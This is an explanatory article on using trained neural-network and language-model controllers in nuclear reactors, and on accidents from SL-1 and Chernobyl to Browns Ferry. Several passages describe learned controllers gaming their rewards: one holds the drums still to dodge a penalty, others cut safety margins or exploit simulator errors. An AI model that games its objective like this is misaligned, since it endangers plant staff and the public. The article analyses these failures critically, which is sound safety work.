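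Tunkle and colleagues tried to correct the behaviour by penalising uneven drum speeds during training. They needed several attempts to train this version, and it still moved the drums unevenly. A larger penalty tended to produce a controller that kept every drum still, which avoided the penalty but was useless for control. A smaller one had little effect. It worked better to give each drum its own copy of one network, so that drums at the same angle received the same command. However, this version lost some accuracy and did slightly worse than PID in the steeper test.

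A fuller reward might look like this:

*r* = 2 − |*p* − *d*| − *aW* − *bH* − *cM*

In this invented example, *W* is the distance the drums moved, *H* is how far the hottest part of the core exceeds the average, and *M* is any shortfall in the margin to a safety limit. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each of these matters relative to accuracy. If *c* is too small, a controller can score higher by cutting into the safety margin to follow the target closely. If *a* is too large, it may hardly move the drums.

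When the target is full power, the term |*p* − *d*| also penalises 98 per cent and 102 per cent equally, although only the second brings the reactor closer to its limits. It adds errors up over time, so it penalises a 4 per cent error lasting one second the same as a 0.1 per cent error lasting forty, although a safety analyst would care much more about the brief large error.

Designers can avoid some of these trade-offs by enforcing limits outside the reward. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof et al., 2025) describes a design for a salt-cooled reactor that does this. A learned supervisor chooses power targets based on the pumps' condition, and a separate program checks each target against limits on pump flow and temperature. Conventional PID controllers then move the control rods. The supervisor can't gain anything by breaking a limit that the program enforces,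 but someone still has to identify the right limits.

### Xenon and other missing information

The ranking reversed in the long test. The learned controller with a single command had an average error of 0.26 per cent, about forty times that of PID. This was still small in absolute terms, and PID had the larger peak error. But the learned controller's error persisted during long periods of steady demand, which should be the easiest part of the task.

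The likely reason is xenon, which hardly changes in a 200-second training run. The simulator calculates the amount of xenon but doesn't pass it to the controller. During training, a given combination of power, target and drum angle nearly always required the same drum speed. Hours into the long test, the amount of xenon had changed, so the same combination required a different speed.

The PID controller doesn't measure xenon either. It sets the drum speed according to the error, so it keeps turning the drums as long as an error remains, gradually cancelling any slow disturbance. The learned controller's training didn't require this behaviour, so the network could settle slightly off target and stay there. Tunkle and colleagues conclude that the network's policy does not directly minimise the error, which they regard as a problem for explaining what it does.

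The researchers suggest training on longer patterns and giving the network more memory of past readings. They deliberately did neither, because they wanted to test how well short training would carry over to long operation. These changes might therefore remove much of the error. Longer training would not help with xenon swings between the two ends of a large core, because a controller that receives only total power can't detect them. It would need measurements from different parts of the core.

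### Changes in the fuel and the sensors

A reactor changes as it operates, even if nothing breaks. In *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues trained a network to find the drum angles that would keep a four-megawatt microreactor critical and its power evenly distributed. The average angle was 91 degrees for fresh fuel, 113 for fuel after two years and 136 for fuel after four.

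Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between training conditions and conditions of use. A controller trained only on fresh fuel might have no training data for drum angles near 136 degrees. It could also turn the drums by the wrong amount. In the Holos-Quad simulator, the reactivity that a drum adds per degree is proportional to the sine of its angle. If the same rule held for this core, a one-degree turn would add about 30 per cent less reactivity after four years than at the start, so a controller trained on fresh fuel would respond too weakly. If ageing made the drums more effective instead, it would respond too strongly and overshoot.

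Radaideh and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by including the fuel's age in the state. But to model the older fuel, they assumed that all the drums stayed at 90 degrees for four years, whereas their controller would turn them much further. Drum position affects where in the core the fuel burns fastest, so a core run by this controller would age somewhat differently from the one it was trained on.

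A second training algorithm in the same study did well on fresh and four-year-old fuel but badly on two-year-old fuel, where its angles left *k* about 0.005 below one, so the reactor could not have sustained its chain reaction. The researchers note that averaging over the three ages made this failure hard to see in the training scores. An average test score can likewise hide a condition in which the controller fails.

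Sensors also drift as they age. If a power sensor reads 2 per cent low, both a PID controller and a learned one will hold the true power about 2 per cent too high. The learned controller may also respond unpredictably, because it combines the power reading with the drum angle, and a false power with a true angle can form a combination that never occurred in training. The noise tests on the Holos-Quad controllers do not address this, because random errors average out over time, whereas drift shifts the readings in one direction. Tunkle and colleagues list biased measurements as a subject for later work.

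### Differences between the simulator and the plant

A simulator can be wrong from the first day of operation, and for a new type of reactor there may be no plant to compare it with. Lim and colleagues used a detailed simulation in place of a salt-cooled reactor because no experimental facility for that plant exists. The simulation is too slow to run live, so they built a faster surrogate model from its data for the digital twin to use. Testing the twin against the simulation can show how well the surrogate copies it, but both could be wrong about the reactor in the same way. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may miss some physical behaviour.

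Their twin partly remedies this by continually adjusting the surrogate as measurements arrive, which should help with anything the sensors detect. Another common method is to vary uncertain values at random during training, such as the strength of the drums or the flow of coolant, so that the controller has to work for a range of plants. This prepares it for uncertainties the engineers know about, but not for a physical effect they left out of the simulator.

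Tests can easily leave out timing. Suppose a reactor's power is 4 per cent below its target, and a controller corrects the whole measured error every second. Assume for simplicity that power responds at once. With current readings, one correction removes the error. If each reading is one second old, the controller makes the same correction twice. The power reaches the target, overshoots by 4 per cent, then keeps swinging between 4 per cent above and 4 per cent below. With readings two seconds old, the swings grow.

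Delay affects conventional controllers too, but engineers have standard ways to calculate how much delay a PID loop can tolerate. That calculation is much harder for a large neural network, so engineers rely more on testing. The Holos-Quad controllers are especially vulnerable to delay because they compare the current power with the power exactly one second earlier. If the readings came two seconds apart, power would appear to change twice as fast as it did. Tunkle and colleagues point out that real drums would not move at regular intervals, and recommend inputs that don't depend on exact timing.

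### How optimisation exploits errors

Training can make an inaccurate simulator more harmful than its average error suggests. An optimiser selects whatever scores best, and some options score well only because the simulator models them incorrectly.

Suppose that an engineer has 100 operating plans that would all perform equally well, and ranks them with a surrogate model. The surrogate's errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. Some plans look better than they are and others look worse, and the engineer picks the one that looks best. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the largest of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero:

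E[max(ε₁, …, ε₁₀₀)] ≈ 2.5σ = 2.5 per cent

The chosen plan therefore appears to be about 2.5 per cent better than the rest, but the whole gain is error. Searching more plans increases this false gain, to about 3.2 per cent with 1,000 equally good plans and nearly 5 per cent with a million. If the score were the margin to a temperature limit, the real margin would be smaller than predicted by that amount. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because it measures the surrogate's error on typical plans, and the search has picked an untypical one.

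In practice the plans would differ in quality, so part of the gain would be real. If their true quality also varied with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the best-looking plan would seem about 3.5 per cent better than average, and about half of that gain would be real. Optimising with a surrogate can therefore still be worthwhile, but the predicted gain needs checking. In principle, this only requires recalculating the best-looking plan with a more accurate method that was not used to choose it.

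Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way over millions of actions. Radaideh and colleagues trained their controller on a surrogate built from 750 runs of Serpent, a detailed physics code. On test cases, the surrogate's value of *k* differed from Serpent's by about 0.0008 on average. The researchers report that their best controller kept the core within 0.0001 of critical, but that figure comes from the surrogate. The true deviation could easily be several times larger. The paper reports no new Serpent run at the angles the controller chose, although three more runs, one for each age of the fuel, would have been enough to check.

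The reward in this study encouraged false precision. It was the reciprocal of the total deviation from the goals, so halving the deviation always doubled the reward, even when the deviation was already smaller than the surrogate's error. An excess of 0.0008 would leave the reactor well short of prompt critical. It would matter mainly if operators set the drums to the calculated angles without correcting for the measured power.

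### A language model that proposes rod moves

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model with 360 million parameters to write control-rod commands, using simulated examples instead of a reward. The model receives the present power and the target, then writes a final position, starting time and speed for each of two groups of rods, called banks. A simulator of a pressurised water reactor carries out the command and calculates the final power.

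More training data improved the results greatly. In 2,000 new runs for each training set, the share that ended within 1 per cent of the target rose from 6.0 per cent with 1,000 training examples to 26.2 per cent with 10,000 and 92.0 per cent with 100,000. The number of runs that missed by more than 10 per cent fell from 771 to 89 and then to zero. In this simulator, at least, training examples alone were enough to produce a fairly reliable controller.

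The comparison with conventional control is less informative. The largest model came within 5 per cent of the target in 97.4 per cent of runs, compared with 40.7 per cent for a simple proportional rule and 75.8 per cent for a version with six settings. But the simulator accepts only one command per run, so neither the model nor the rules could measure the power during the run and correct it, as an ordinary plant controller does continually. Lee and colleagues say that their simple rule does not represent the best conventional practice.

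When the largest model missed the requested power by more than 5 per cent, it had nearly always moved both banks at once. It did this in 75 runs and missed by that much in 52 of them. All these misses occurred when the requested change in power was less than 10 per cent, so the error could be as large as the change. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the largest errors, putting the worst case under 2 per cent in one place and the 99th percentile at 7.22 per cent in another. The first figure can't be right, because 2.6 per cent of the runs missed by more than 5 per cent.

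The paper's figures for reliance on a single bank, 76 and 95 per cent, appear to measure different things. The largest model moved only bank 2 in 76.1 per cent of runs and only bank 1 in another 20.0 per cent, so it moved just one bank in 96.1 per cent of runs. The abstract's 95 per cent is probably this total, rounded. The 76 per cent figure measures dependence on a particular bank. In the training examples, bank 2 moved alone only about 30 per cent of the time.

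The controller's preference for bank 2 made sense in the simulator because every run began with bank 1 fully withdrawn and bank 2 partly inserted, where a small movement has a large effect. To test how much the preference depended on these starting positions, Lee and colleagues trained another version on both the original positions and the reverse, with an input indicating which applied. With the banks reversed, this version used bank 1 alone more than twice as often, which suggests that it had learned something about which bank was more effective.

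It was less precise, however, coming within 1 per cent in 67.3 per cent of runs from the original positions and 58.4 per cent from the reversed ones, where the largest error reached 21.2 per cent. This version was trained from both sets of positions, so the test doesn't show how it would perform from unfamiliar ones. Varying the time allowed for the change had a greater effect, and a version that had to handle anything from 60 to 100 seconds came within 1 per cent in only 22.4 per cent of runs. The 92 per cent result therefore applies to one starting arrangement and one fixed period.

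Every run also consisted of a single change from full power in a plant with no faults. Lee and colleagues did not test failed sensors or damaged rod drives, and the model does not output a confidence level with its commands. They claim reliability only for conditions like those they sampled, and say that safety in a real plant would require much more. For the near future, they propose that the model suggest commands, which people or automatic checks would test in a detailed simulator before approving them. This would catch many of the model's mistakes, but if the training simulator and the checking simulator have the same error in the strength of a rod bank, a wrong command could pass in both.

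## Could a learned controller cause an uncontrolled chain reaction?

Suppose one of the training failures already described causes a learned controller to withdraw control rods when it should leave them still. The withdrawal adds reactivity, and power rises until a scram or feedback from heat stops it. Serious fuel damage usually occurs only if the withdrawal adds more reactivity than heating can safely offset and the scram fails or comes too late.

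### How quickly power rises

The relation that Purdue's engineers used to measure the strength of their auxiliary rod also shows how fast power would rise after such an error. With one average group of delayed neutrons in place of six, it becomes

ρ = Λ / *T* + β / (1 + λ*T*)

As before, *T* is the reactor period, the time in which power grows about 2.7-fold, β is the fraction of neutrons that are delayed, and λ is the decay rate of the nuclei that produce them. Λ is the generation time, the average time between one fission and the next in a chain. Reasonable values for a water-cooled reactor are β = 0.0065, λ = 0.08 per second and Λ = 20 microseconds.

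If ρ is well below β, the first term hardly matters and *T* is close to (β − ρ) / (λρ), so the slow decay of fission products determines how fast the power changes. If ρ is above β, *T* is close to Λ / (ρ − β), and the generation time determines it instead. The table shows what happens when a steady reactor suddenly gains reactivity and nothing counteracts it.

| Reactivity added | Share of delayed fraction | Power just afterwards | Period |
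|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00065 | One tenth | 1.1 times the starting level | About 110 seconds |
| 0.00325 | Half | Twice the starting level | About 12 seconds |
| 0.00715 | 1.1 times | Still climbing | About 0.03 seconds |

Raising reactivity from a tenth of the delayed neutron fraction to half of it makes power rise about nine times as fast. Raising it from half to 1.1 times the fraction makes power rise about 400 times as fast again. At 1.1 times the fraction, power would reach nearly 300 times its starting level after a tenth of a second, long before a scram could take effect.

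Fuel loses reactivity as it heats up, which counteracts these additions. In the Holos-Quad microreactor model that Tunkle and colleagues used, each extra degree in the fuel removes about 0.00003 of reactivity. Warming the fuel by 23 degrees would therefore cancel the smallest addition in the table, and 250 degrees would cancel the largest. Fuel can often withstand such a rise. But when a reactor is prompt critical, power is already very high by the time the heat has cancelled the added reactivity, and the fuel keeps heating until power comes down. Some research reactors can survive this routinely. Operators of TRIGA reactors deliberately make them prompt critical for a fraction of a second, and can do so safely because the fuel loses reactivity so quickly as it heats that the pulse ends before it does any damage.

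Motors also add reactivity gradually. Tunkle and colleagues capped the drum speed at half a degree per second, partly because adding reactivity rapidly can be dangerous. Their paper gives a maximum drum worth of 0.0051 and a delayed fraction of 0.0048, but it is unclear whether the drum worth is for one drum or all eight. If it is for all eight, turning them from halfway to fully outwards would add about half the delayed fraction over three minutes. If it is for each drum, the same movement would add more than four times the delayed fraction, and the reactor would pass prompt critical after about 27 seconds if heating did not slow the reaction.

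Heating would begin well before that, so the second case is less alarming than it sounds. But both cases involve the same trained network and the same wrong command, and differ only in how much reactivity the designers let the controller change. Tunkle and colleagues did not test their controllers in accidents that might involve prompt criticality, on the grounds that the reactor has separate emergency rods. They regard such tests as crucial before anyone seriously considers learned control for a real reactor.

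How much a controller can change reactivity, and how fast, therefore limits the harm from a wrong command, but only if the core's own feedback opposes a rise in power.

### The accident that designers already assume

The US criteria require protection against accidental rod withdrawal, and the *AP1000 Design Control Document* shows how analysts test that protection for the AP1000, a large Westinghouse pressurised water reactor. The document lists a malfunction of the reactor control or rod control system as a possible cause and classifies the event as a fault of moderate frequency. The calculation starts from the movement of the rods, regardless of what commanded it.

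One version begins with the reactor at a billionth of full power. The analysts add reactivity faster than the two strongest neighbouring banks of rods could if they withdrew together at their top speed of 114 centimetres per minute. They assume that the scram signal comes at 35 per cent of full power instead of the intended 25, and that the strongest rod fails to drop. Power rises rapidly, but the heating of the fuel limits the rise until the rods fall. So little energy has built up by then that the heat leaving the fuel never reaches its normal full-power value. The calculation predicts no damage to the fuel or its cladding.

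Another version begins at full power and covers a wide range of withdrawal speeds. The fastest withdrawal adds about 0.0011 of reactivity per second, which would use up the delayed fraction in six seconds if nothing counteracted it. It triggers a scram on neutron level before the fuel and water have warmed much. A slow withdrawal heats both gradually, and the scram comes later, when a combination of temperatures crosses its limit. The slow cases come closer to the point where a layer of steam would insulate the cladding and let it overheat, but all stay within the design limit. A learned controller that is slightly wrong for several minutes could therefore use up more of the safety margin than one that makes a sudden, obvious mistake.

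In one set of cases, where the reactor started at 10 per cent power with strong feedback, the rods could withdraw completely from their permitted positions and power would level off at about 35 per cent without a scram. The result depends on both conditions, and the document makes no similar claim about a withdrawal from full power.

The AP1000 reactivity accident with the most severe radiological consequences starts with a mechanical failure. The housing of a control rod drive breaks and the pressure in the reactor throws the rod out, a movement no software command can produce.

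### What the analysis takes for granted

These results depend on equipment between the controller and the rods that limits how the rods can move. In the AP1000, the electrical supply to the drives allows no more than two banks to withdraw at once, and only in a set order. If a learned controller could only signal this equipment to move the rods in or out, its worst command would fall within the range the analysts covered. But if designers replaced the equipment with software that could move each rod separately, the controller's worst command might fall outside that range.

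When one control rod withdraws while its neighbours stay in, the fuel around it can overheat even though total power has changed only moderately. According to the AP1000 analysis, no single electrical or mechanical failure can cause this at full power. It would take several wiring faults, or repeated operator errors despite alarms. Because the analysts consider such combinations improbable, they accept that slight fuel damage may result, which they would not accept from the withdrawal of a whole bank of rods.

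Operators can, however, move one rod on purpose, since they need to retrieve rods that have dropped. If a learned controller had the same ability, one software error could make it withdraw a single rod. The event would no longer require several failures, so the case for tolerating some fuel damage would be much weaker.

Older plants have already had trouble with this assumption. The NRC's *Guidance on Spurious Withdrawals of Single Control Rods in Pressurized Water Reactors* (2016) says operating experience and design reviews have shown that single failures can withdraw single rods. It asks applicants to analyse failures that cause an action as well as those that prevent one, including failures that move several rods or move rods out of sequence. Such an analysis would cover much of what faulty control software could do, provided that someone repeats it when the software changes. The NRC's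 *Uncontrolled Control Rod Assembly Withdrawal at Power*, a review plan from 1975, had already linked the analysis to the control method, calling for analysis of the withdrawal of a whole bank in a pressurised water reactor but a single rod in a boiling water reactor, "with current control modes".

The analysis also assumes that the rods start from permitted positions. Withdrawing a rod can only add the reactivity that the rod was suppressing, so the deeper a controller has inserted the rods, the more reactivity it can add by withdrawing them. Alarms warn AP1000 operators when a bank goes too deep. A controller that also managed the boron in the coolant could slowly drive the rods too deep by diluting the boron and inserting rods to hold power steady. Dilution adds reactivity more slowly than the rod withdrawals in the analysis, but it can continue for much longer. If nobody stopped it, it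 could add more reactivity than a scram can remove.

Automatic control can make a minor fault worse even without machine learning. If an AP1000 control rod drops into the core by accident, power falls. Under manual control, the core cools slightly, regains reactivity and returns smoothly to its earlier power. Under automatic control, the system detects the drop in power and withdraws a bank of control rods to restore it, and power may overshoot. The analysts therefore use automatic control as the limiting case, and find that the fuel stays within its limits.

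### SL-1

One of the few severe reactivity accidents in a power reactor happened while the control rods were disconnected from their drives. On 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting the rods during a shutdown of SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho that produced about three megawatts of heat. The work required one of them to lift the central rod about ten centimetres. Investigators concluded that he pulled it out about fifty centimetres in roughly half a second, but nobody knows why.

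The rod added a reactivity of about 0.024, more than three times the delayed fraction. Power reached nearly 20,000 megawatts within a few thousandths of a second, and part of the fuel vaporised. Steam drove the water above the core against the lid of the reactor vessel. The impact made the vessel jump almost three metres, and all three men died.

This excursion required a rod that could make the reactor prompt critical by itself, and a person who could move it about fifty times as fast as an AP1000 drive moves its rods. At the AP1000's speed, the same movement would have taken 27 seconds. That might still have damaged SL-1, since the total reactivity added would have been the same, but there would have been time for the water to heat and boil and for a working protection system to respond.

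Since the accident, designers have made it standard for a reactor to be able to shut down with its strongest rod stuck outside the core, so it cannot depend on one rod as SL-1 did. A learned controller in a modern power reactor would have no single rod that strong to withdraw, and could not withdraw one as quickly. The accident is more relevant to small reactors with few control elements, where each one controls a larger share of the reactivity, and to maintenance, when people can bypass the usual limits.

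### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident did not require any control rod to move unusually fast. On 25 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 began reducing power to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could still supply enough electricity to run the plant's pumps. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, so they held the reactor at about half power for roughly eleven hours. Shortly after midnight, during a switch between automatic control modes, the reactor's heat output fell to 30 megawatts, about 1 per cent of normal.

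The Soviet account presented in 1986 attributed this fall to an operator's mistake. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's safety advisers revised their earlier conclusions, reports that there was apparently no such mistake and that the cause is unknown. The operators managed to bring the power back to only 200 megawatts, but they went ahead with the test even though the plan called for 700.

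By then, the reactor was in a dangerous state. Xenon had built up at low power, and the operators had withdrawn control rods to compensate. They were also running all eight main pumps, which left less steam in the core. Because steam adds reactivity in this design, having less of it forced them to withdraw still more rods, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This left a margin equivalent to about eight inserted rods. According to the same magazine, the rules required the chief engineer's permission to operate with fewer than 26 and a shutdown below 15.

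With so few rods in the core, the effect of steam on reactivity became much stronger. Calculations cited in the IAEA report show that even in normal operation with partly used fuel, a complete loss of water would have added reactivity equal to four to five times the delayed fraction. The water entering the core was also close to boiling, so a small disturbance could produce a lot of steam. When the test began at 1:23 a.m., the turbine slowed, and so did the four pumps it was powering. Less water flowed through the core, more of it boiled, and reactivity rose.

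About 36 seconds into the test, an operator pressed the scram button. The rods needed 18 seconds to go in fully. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing part, and when a rod started from its highest position, this graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons in this reactor, so the scram initially added reactivity there. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, power had passed 530 megawatts, and six seconds after that, instruments signalled a ruptured fuel channel. The IAEA's advisers do not claim to know what started the final rise in power, but they think the insertion of the rods was probably decisive.

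Staff had also disabled some protections, to which the 1986 account gave great weight and the 1992 report gives less. They had disconnected the emergency cooling with the chief engineer's approval. The advisers criticise this as poor practice but believe it made no difference to the accident. Staff had also blocked a signal that would have scrammed the reactor when the turbine stopped. In 1986, the advisers believed that this scram would have saved the reactor. Once they knew about the rods, they concluded that the scram might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

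### What an optimiser could have reproduced

A controller trained only to hold a target power would very likely have withdrawn the rods, because that is the correct response to xenon if the reward counts only power. The power reading would not have shown that the reactivity margin was shrinking, and the plant's computer, about fifty metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. The margin was not part of the automatic protection either.

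A simulator might not have revealed the danger either. The reactor's design documents stated that steam would reduce reactivity both at first and in long-term operation. A controller trained in a simulator built from those documents would have wrongly learned that more steam meant less power. Soviet engineers had discovered the problem with the rods at the Ignalina plant in 1983, but the chief designer promised changes that never reached the reactors.

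The steam feedback, the graphite sections and the slow scram were features of the plant, so the controller could not have created them. It could only have brought the reactor to a state in which they were dangerous. It would not have chosen to run the test at the wrong power unless someone had given it that target.

Automation might have prevented the accident. The plant's records show a margin of 13.2 rods at 7:10 a.m. on 25 April, already below the limit of 15 and about eighteen hours before the explosion. A simple program that measured the margin reliably and shut the reactor down at the limit would have ended the test then. The rule existed, but it depended on people who, according to the IAEA's advisers, did not understand its importance for safety and thought it was meant to help them keep power evenly distributed.

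In a pressurised water reactor, the same tendency to withdraw rods would do much less harm. These reactors often run with most of their rods already out of the core, so those rods have no more reactivity to add, and they can fall back in within a few seconds. Boiling also lowers the power. At Chernobyl, steam could add several times the delayed neutron fraction in reactivity without any further command, so the accident was not limited by how much reactivity the controller could add. An assessment of a learned controller therefore has to cover the size and sign of the feedback as well as the strength and speed of the rods.

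### EBR-II and the value of leaving the rods alone

Three weeks before the Chernobyl accident, engineers in Idaho showed that feedback can also protect a reactor by lowering its power. On 3 April 1986, they ran two tests on the Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a sodium-cooled reactor that produced about 60 megawatts of heat. Both tests began at full power with the automatic scram disabled. In one, the engineers switched off the pumps that drove sodium through the core. In the other, they stopped removing heat from the sodium. Both times the reactor's power fell by itself to a very low level, and the fuel was undamaged.

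The hot sodium and steel expanded, which let more neutrons escape from the small core and lowered its reactivity. EBR-II's metal fuel conducted heat well, so it ran only moderately hotter than the sodium around it and regained little reactivity as it cooled. A large pool of sodium absorbed the remaining heat.

The tests are good evidence that a reactor can survive serious failures of its cooling controls without a scram. They are weaker evidence about a bad rod controller, because the control rods did not move. If a controller had been set to hold full power during the first test, it would have withdrawn rods to restore the power lost through expansion, as the AP1000's automatic control does after a rod drops. The reactor would have kept producing heat while the flow of sodium dwindled. The controller's ability to keep the power up would again depend on how much reactivity the rods had left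 to add.

The result also doesn't apply to every sodium-cooled reactor. Some large designs gain reactivity if sodium boils in the middle of the core, where few neutrons escape.

### Chain reactions in fuel plants

A chain reaction can also start by accident in a factory that processes uranium. On 30 September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a solution of uranium enriched to nearly 19 per cent. The approved process used a tall, narrow column, but to save time the workers poured the solution from steel buckets into a wide tank meant for another step. The limit for a batch was 2.4 kilograms of uranium, and the tank held about 16 when the chain reaction started. It continued on and off for around twenty hours, until other workers drained the jacket of water around the tank. The water had been reflecting neutrons back into the solution. Two of the three workers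 closest to the accident died from radiation.

The shape of the tank mattered because neutrons are produced throughout a solution but escape through its surface. For a cylinder of diameter *d* and height *h*, the ratio of surface to volume is

*S* / *V* = 4 / *d* + 2 / *h*

In a tall column, the first term dominates, so halving the diameter nearly doubles the surface through which each litre can lose neutrons. The tank at Tokaimura was about 45 centimetres across, and the column less than 20. If a vessel is narrow enough, the solution it was designed for cannot sustain a chain reaction, even when the vessel is full. Engineers call this safe geometry. They must also keep such vessels apart, because neutrons from one can enter the next.

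No software was involved at Tokaimura, but a learned system might take the same shortcut. A program that schedules batches and is rewarded for output would choose a large tank over a slow column if nothing in its instructions excluded the tank. If every vessel it can fill has a safe geometry, even the worst schedule should only waste money and uranium, not start a chain reaction. But many plants can't use narrow vessels for every step, and rely instead on limits on mass or concentration. At those steps, an error in the program's estimate of how much uranium a tank already contains could lead to a chain reaction.

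Fuel plants commonly follow the double contingency principle, under which at least two unlikely, independent changes must occur before a chain reaction is possible. One could be a transfer of too much solution, and another a faulty measurement of its concentration. If the same learned system estimates the concentration and orders the transfer, one error can cause both, and the plant loses the independence its safety case depends on. Engineers would need to keep a separate measurement, or a valve that the software cannot open. Most fuel plants have an alarm that tells workers to leave when a chain reaction starts, but no equivalent of a reactor's scram to stop it.

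## Could faulty control software lead to loss of cooling and a release?

A scram ends a reactor's chain reaction, but decay heat can still melt the fuel if cooling fails. Control software can disturb cooling in more ways than it can disturb the chain reaction, because cooling depends on many pumps, valves and power supplies, most of them outside the protection system. Software faults in such equipment have shut reactors down and, in one case, spilled coolant. No software fault is known to have melted the core of a power reactor.

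### How a cooling accident starts

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of narrow tubes in the steam generators and boils a separate supply of water around them. The steam drives the turbine, then condenses, and pumps return the water to the steam generators as feedwater. Valves adjust the flow to keep the water level steady.

A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat boils about 1.6 tonnes of water in its steam generators every second. Suppose the steam generators hold 200 tonnes, a reasonable figure for a large plant. If the feedwater stops while the reactor stays at full power, they boil dry in about two minutes. If the reactor scrams after one minute, half the water remains, and the heat drops so much that this water lasts between half an hour and an hour. The protection system therefore has to shut down the reactor quickly, but there is more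 time to start the backup cooling.

Valves can also start an accident by opening. Charlebois, Clarke and colleagues describe a case in *The 1994 Loss of Coolant Incident at Pickering NGS*. On 10 December 1994, a rubber diaphragm broke in a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Pickering plant in Canada. The valve failed open, and the reactor shut down automatically. When the pressure recovered, two safety valves opened, and one of them opened and closed so rapidly that the shocks cracked its inlet pipe. Coolant escaped through the crack, and emergency cooling started. Operators stopped the leak, and no abnormal radioactivity got out.

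The Pickering fault was mechanical, but a wrong command to open the same valve could have started a similar sequence. Software could at least have closed the valve again after a wrong command, but not after the diaphragm broke. The pipe cracked after the reactor had shut down, so changes in pressure can still be dangerous after a successful scram.

Some control software also keeps working after a shutdown. *Overall Plant Control* (1996), a training text for Canadian reactors, describes a program that controls pressure in the boilers (the Canadian term for steam generators). When the turbine stops suddenly, the program opens valves to release steam so that the boilers' safety valves don't have to open. If the program releases too little steam, the safety valves can still open by themselves.

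An electrical fault can have the widest effects because it can stop many pumps at once. The main pumps run on power from the grid or the plant's own generator. If both sources fail, diesel generators power the emergency pumps, and batteries power the instruments and some valves.

### From a feedwater error to a release

The feedwater system is a likely place for early use of learned control because most plants class it as non-safety equipment. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that nuclear plants were using AI only in non-safety applications.

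Feedwater is also difficult to control. When the turbine takes more steam, pressure in the steam generator drops and the bubbles in its water expand, so the measured level rises even though the amount of water is falling. A controller that used only the level would cut the feedwater when the steam generator needed more. Conventional controllers usually avoid this by comparing the flow of steam leaving with the flow of water entering. This works less well at low power, where flow meters are less accurate.

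Suppose engineers trained a feedwater controller mainly on full-power operation, and the plant is now starting up after an outage. The false rise in level is larger than in training, and the controller closes the valves too far. The steam generators keep losing water. An alarm sounds, and operators may take over and open the valves by hand.

If they don't, the protection system detects the low level with its own sensors. It scrams the reactor and starts the auxiliary feedwater, a separate set of pumps for cooling the plant after a shutdown. Many plants drive one of these pumps with steam so that it can run without the main electrical supply. If the pumps work, the controller's error leads to a day or two of lost production.

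For the fuel to melt, the auxiliary feedwater has to fail too. At Three Mile Island, closed valves blocked it for the first eight minutes. In June 1985, a control fault in a main feedwater pump started an event in which the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost both its main and auxiliary feedwater. An operator pressed the wrong buttons, which cut the steam generators off from the auxiliary supply, and then the auxiliary pumps ran too fast and shut off automatically. Staff restored the flow by hand in about twelve minutes, before the fuel was damaged.

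Without feedwater, the steam generators boil dry and the water in the reactor heats up until its pressure opens relief valves. At many plants, operators can still cool the core by pumping in cold water and letting steam out through those valves. If this also fails, the water boils away and uncovers the fuel, usually within a few hours. The cladding then overheats and reacts with steam, and the fuel begins to melt.

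A release to the environment also requires a path out of the containment. When cladding fails, fission products enter the coolant, which carries them into the containment, according to *LOCA Analysis* (2000), a Canadian course text on loss-of-coolant accidents. Some become airborne, but most of the soluble ones stay in the water. An intact containment can hold nearly all of this material. The material can escape if high pressure or a hydrogen explosion damages the building, or if a pipe through the wall stays open.

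Radioactive material can also escape through the steam generators, whose tubes separate the radioactive coolant from steam that can leave the building. Hot gas from a damaged core can weaken these tubes, especially when no water surrounds them. If a tube breaks while a steam valve is stuck open, fission products can bypass the containment. Loss of feedwater can therefore contribute to both the melting of the core and the release.

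### Bruce 4

Canadian CANDU reactors can refuel while they are running. A fuelling machine seals itself to the end of a tube of fuel and coolant and, while attached, helps hold the coolant in. On 23 January 1990, the machine at Unit 4 of the Bruce plant in Ontario dropped during refuelling, and the reactor leaked coolant.

*Let the Facts Speak*, a list of accidents compiled by anti-nuclear campaigners, reports that the Canadian regulator blamed "a long standing error" in the machine's software. About twelve tonnes of heavy water spilled into the reactor vault. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is the coolant in these reactors.

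The Laka Foundation's *INES 2* lists the accident at level 2 of the seven-level international scale for nuclear events. The scale puts fuel melting at level 4 or above, so the rating is consistent with a leak that the remaining defences contained. The account of the cause is less certain, because it comes from campaigners quoting the regulator.

The machine could breach the coolant boundary directly, without first causing a disturbance for the protection system to correct. A scram could reduce the heat in the core but couldn't reseal the tube. If designers gave a learned system control of such a machine, they would need a safeguard on the machine itself, such as a mechanical lock that holds it in place while it is attached.

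The error had also been in the software for a long time. Years of successful operation may be only weak evidence against a fault that appears only under an unusual combination of conditions, and the same would be true of a trained network.

### Browns Ferry 3

On 19 August 2006, two pumps that circulate water through the core stopped at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama. Without these pumps, such a reactor can have too much power for its low flow, and power and flow may start to swing. Operators scrammed (rapidly shut down) the reactor, as their procedures required.

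According to an NRC information notice (2007), both pump controllers had stopped responding because of excessive traffic on the plant's internal data network. Devices on such a network must spend time reading every broadcast message, even those meant for other devices. Too many messages can delay a controller's response to commands or make it stop responding. Tests at the plant confirmed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to do this.

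A third controller, which ran equipment for purifying the returning water, failed at the same time. It had two redundant parts, but both depended on the same network. Investigators could not determine whether this controller had flooded the network with messages or had failed because of traffic from elsewhere. Its manufacturer thought the second explanation was more likely.

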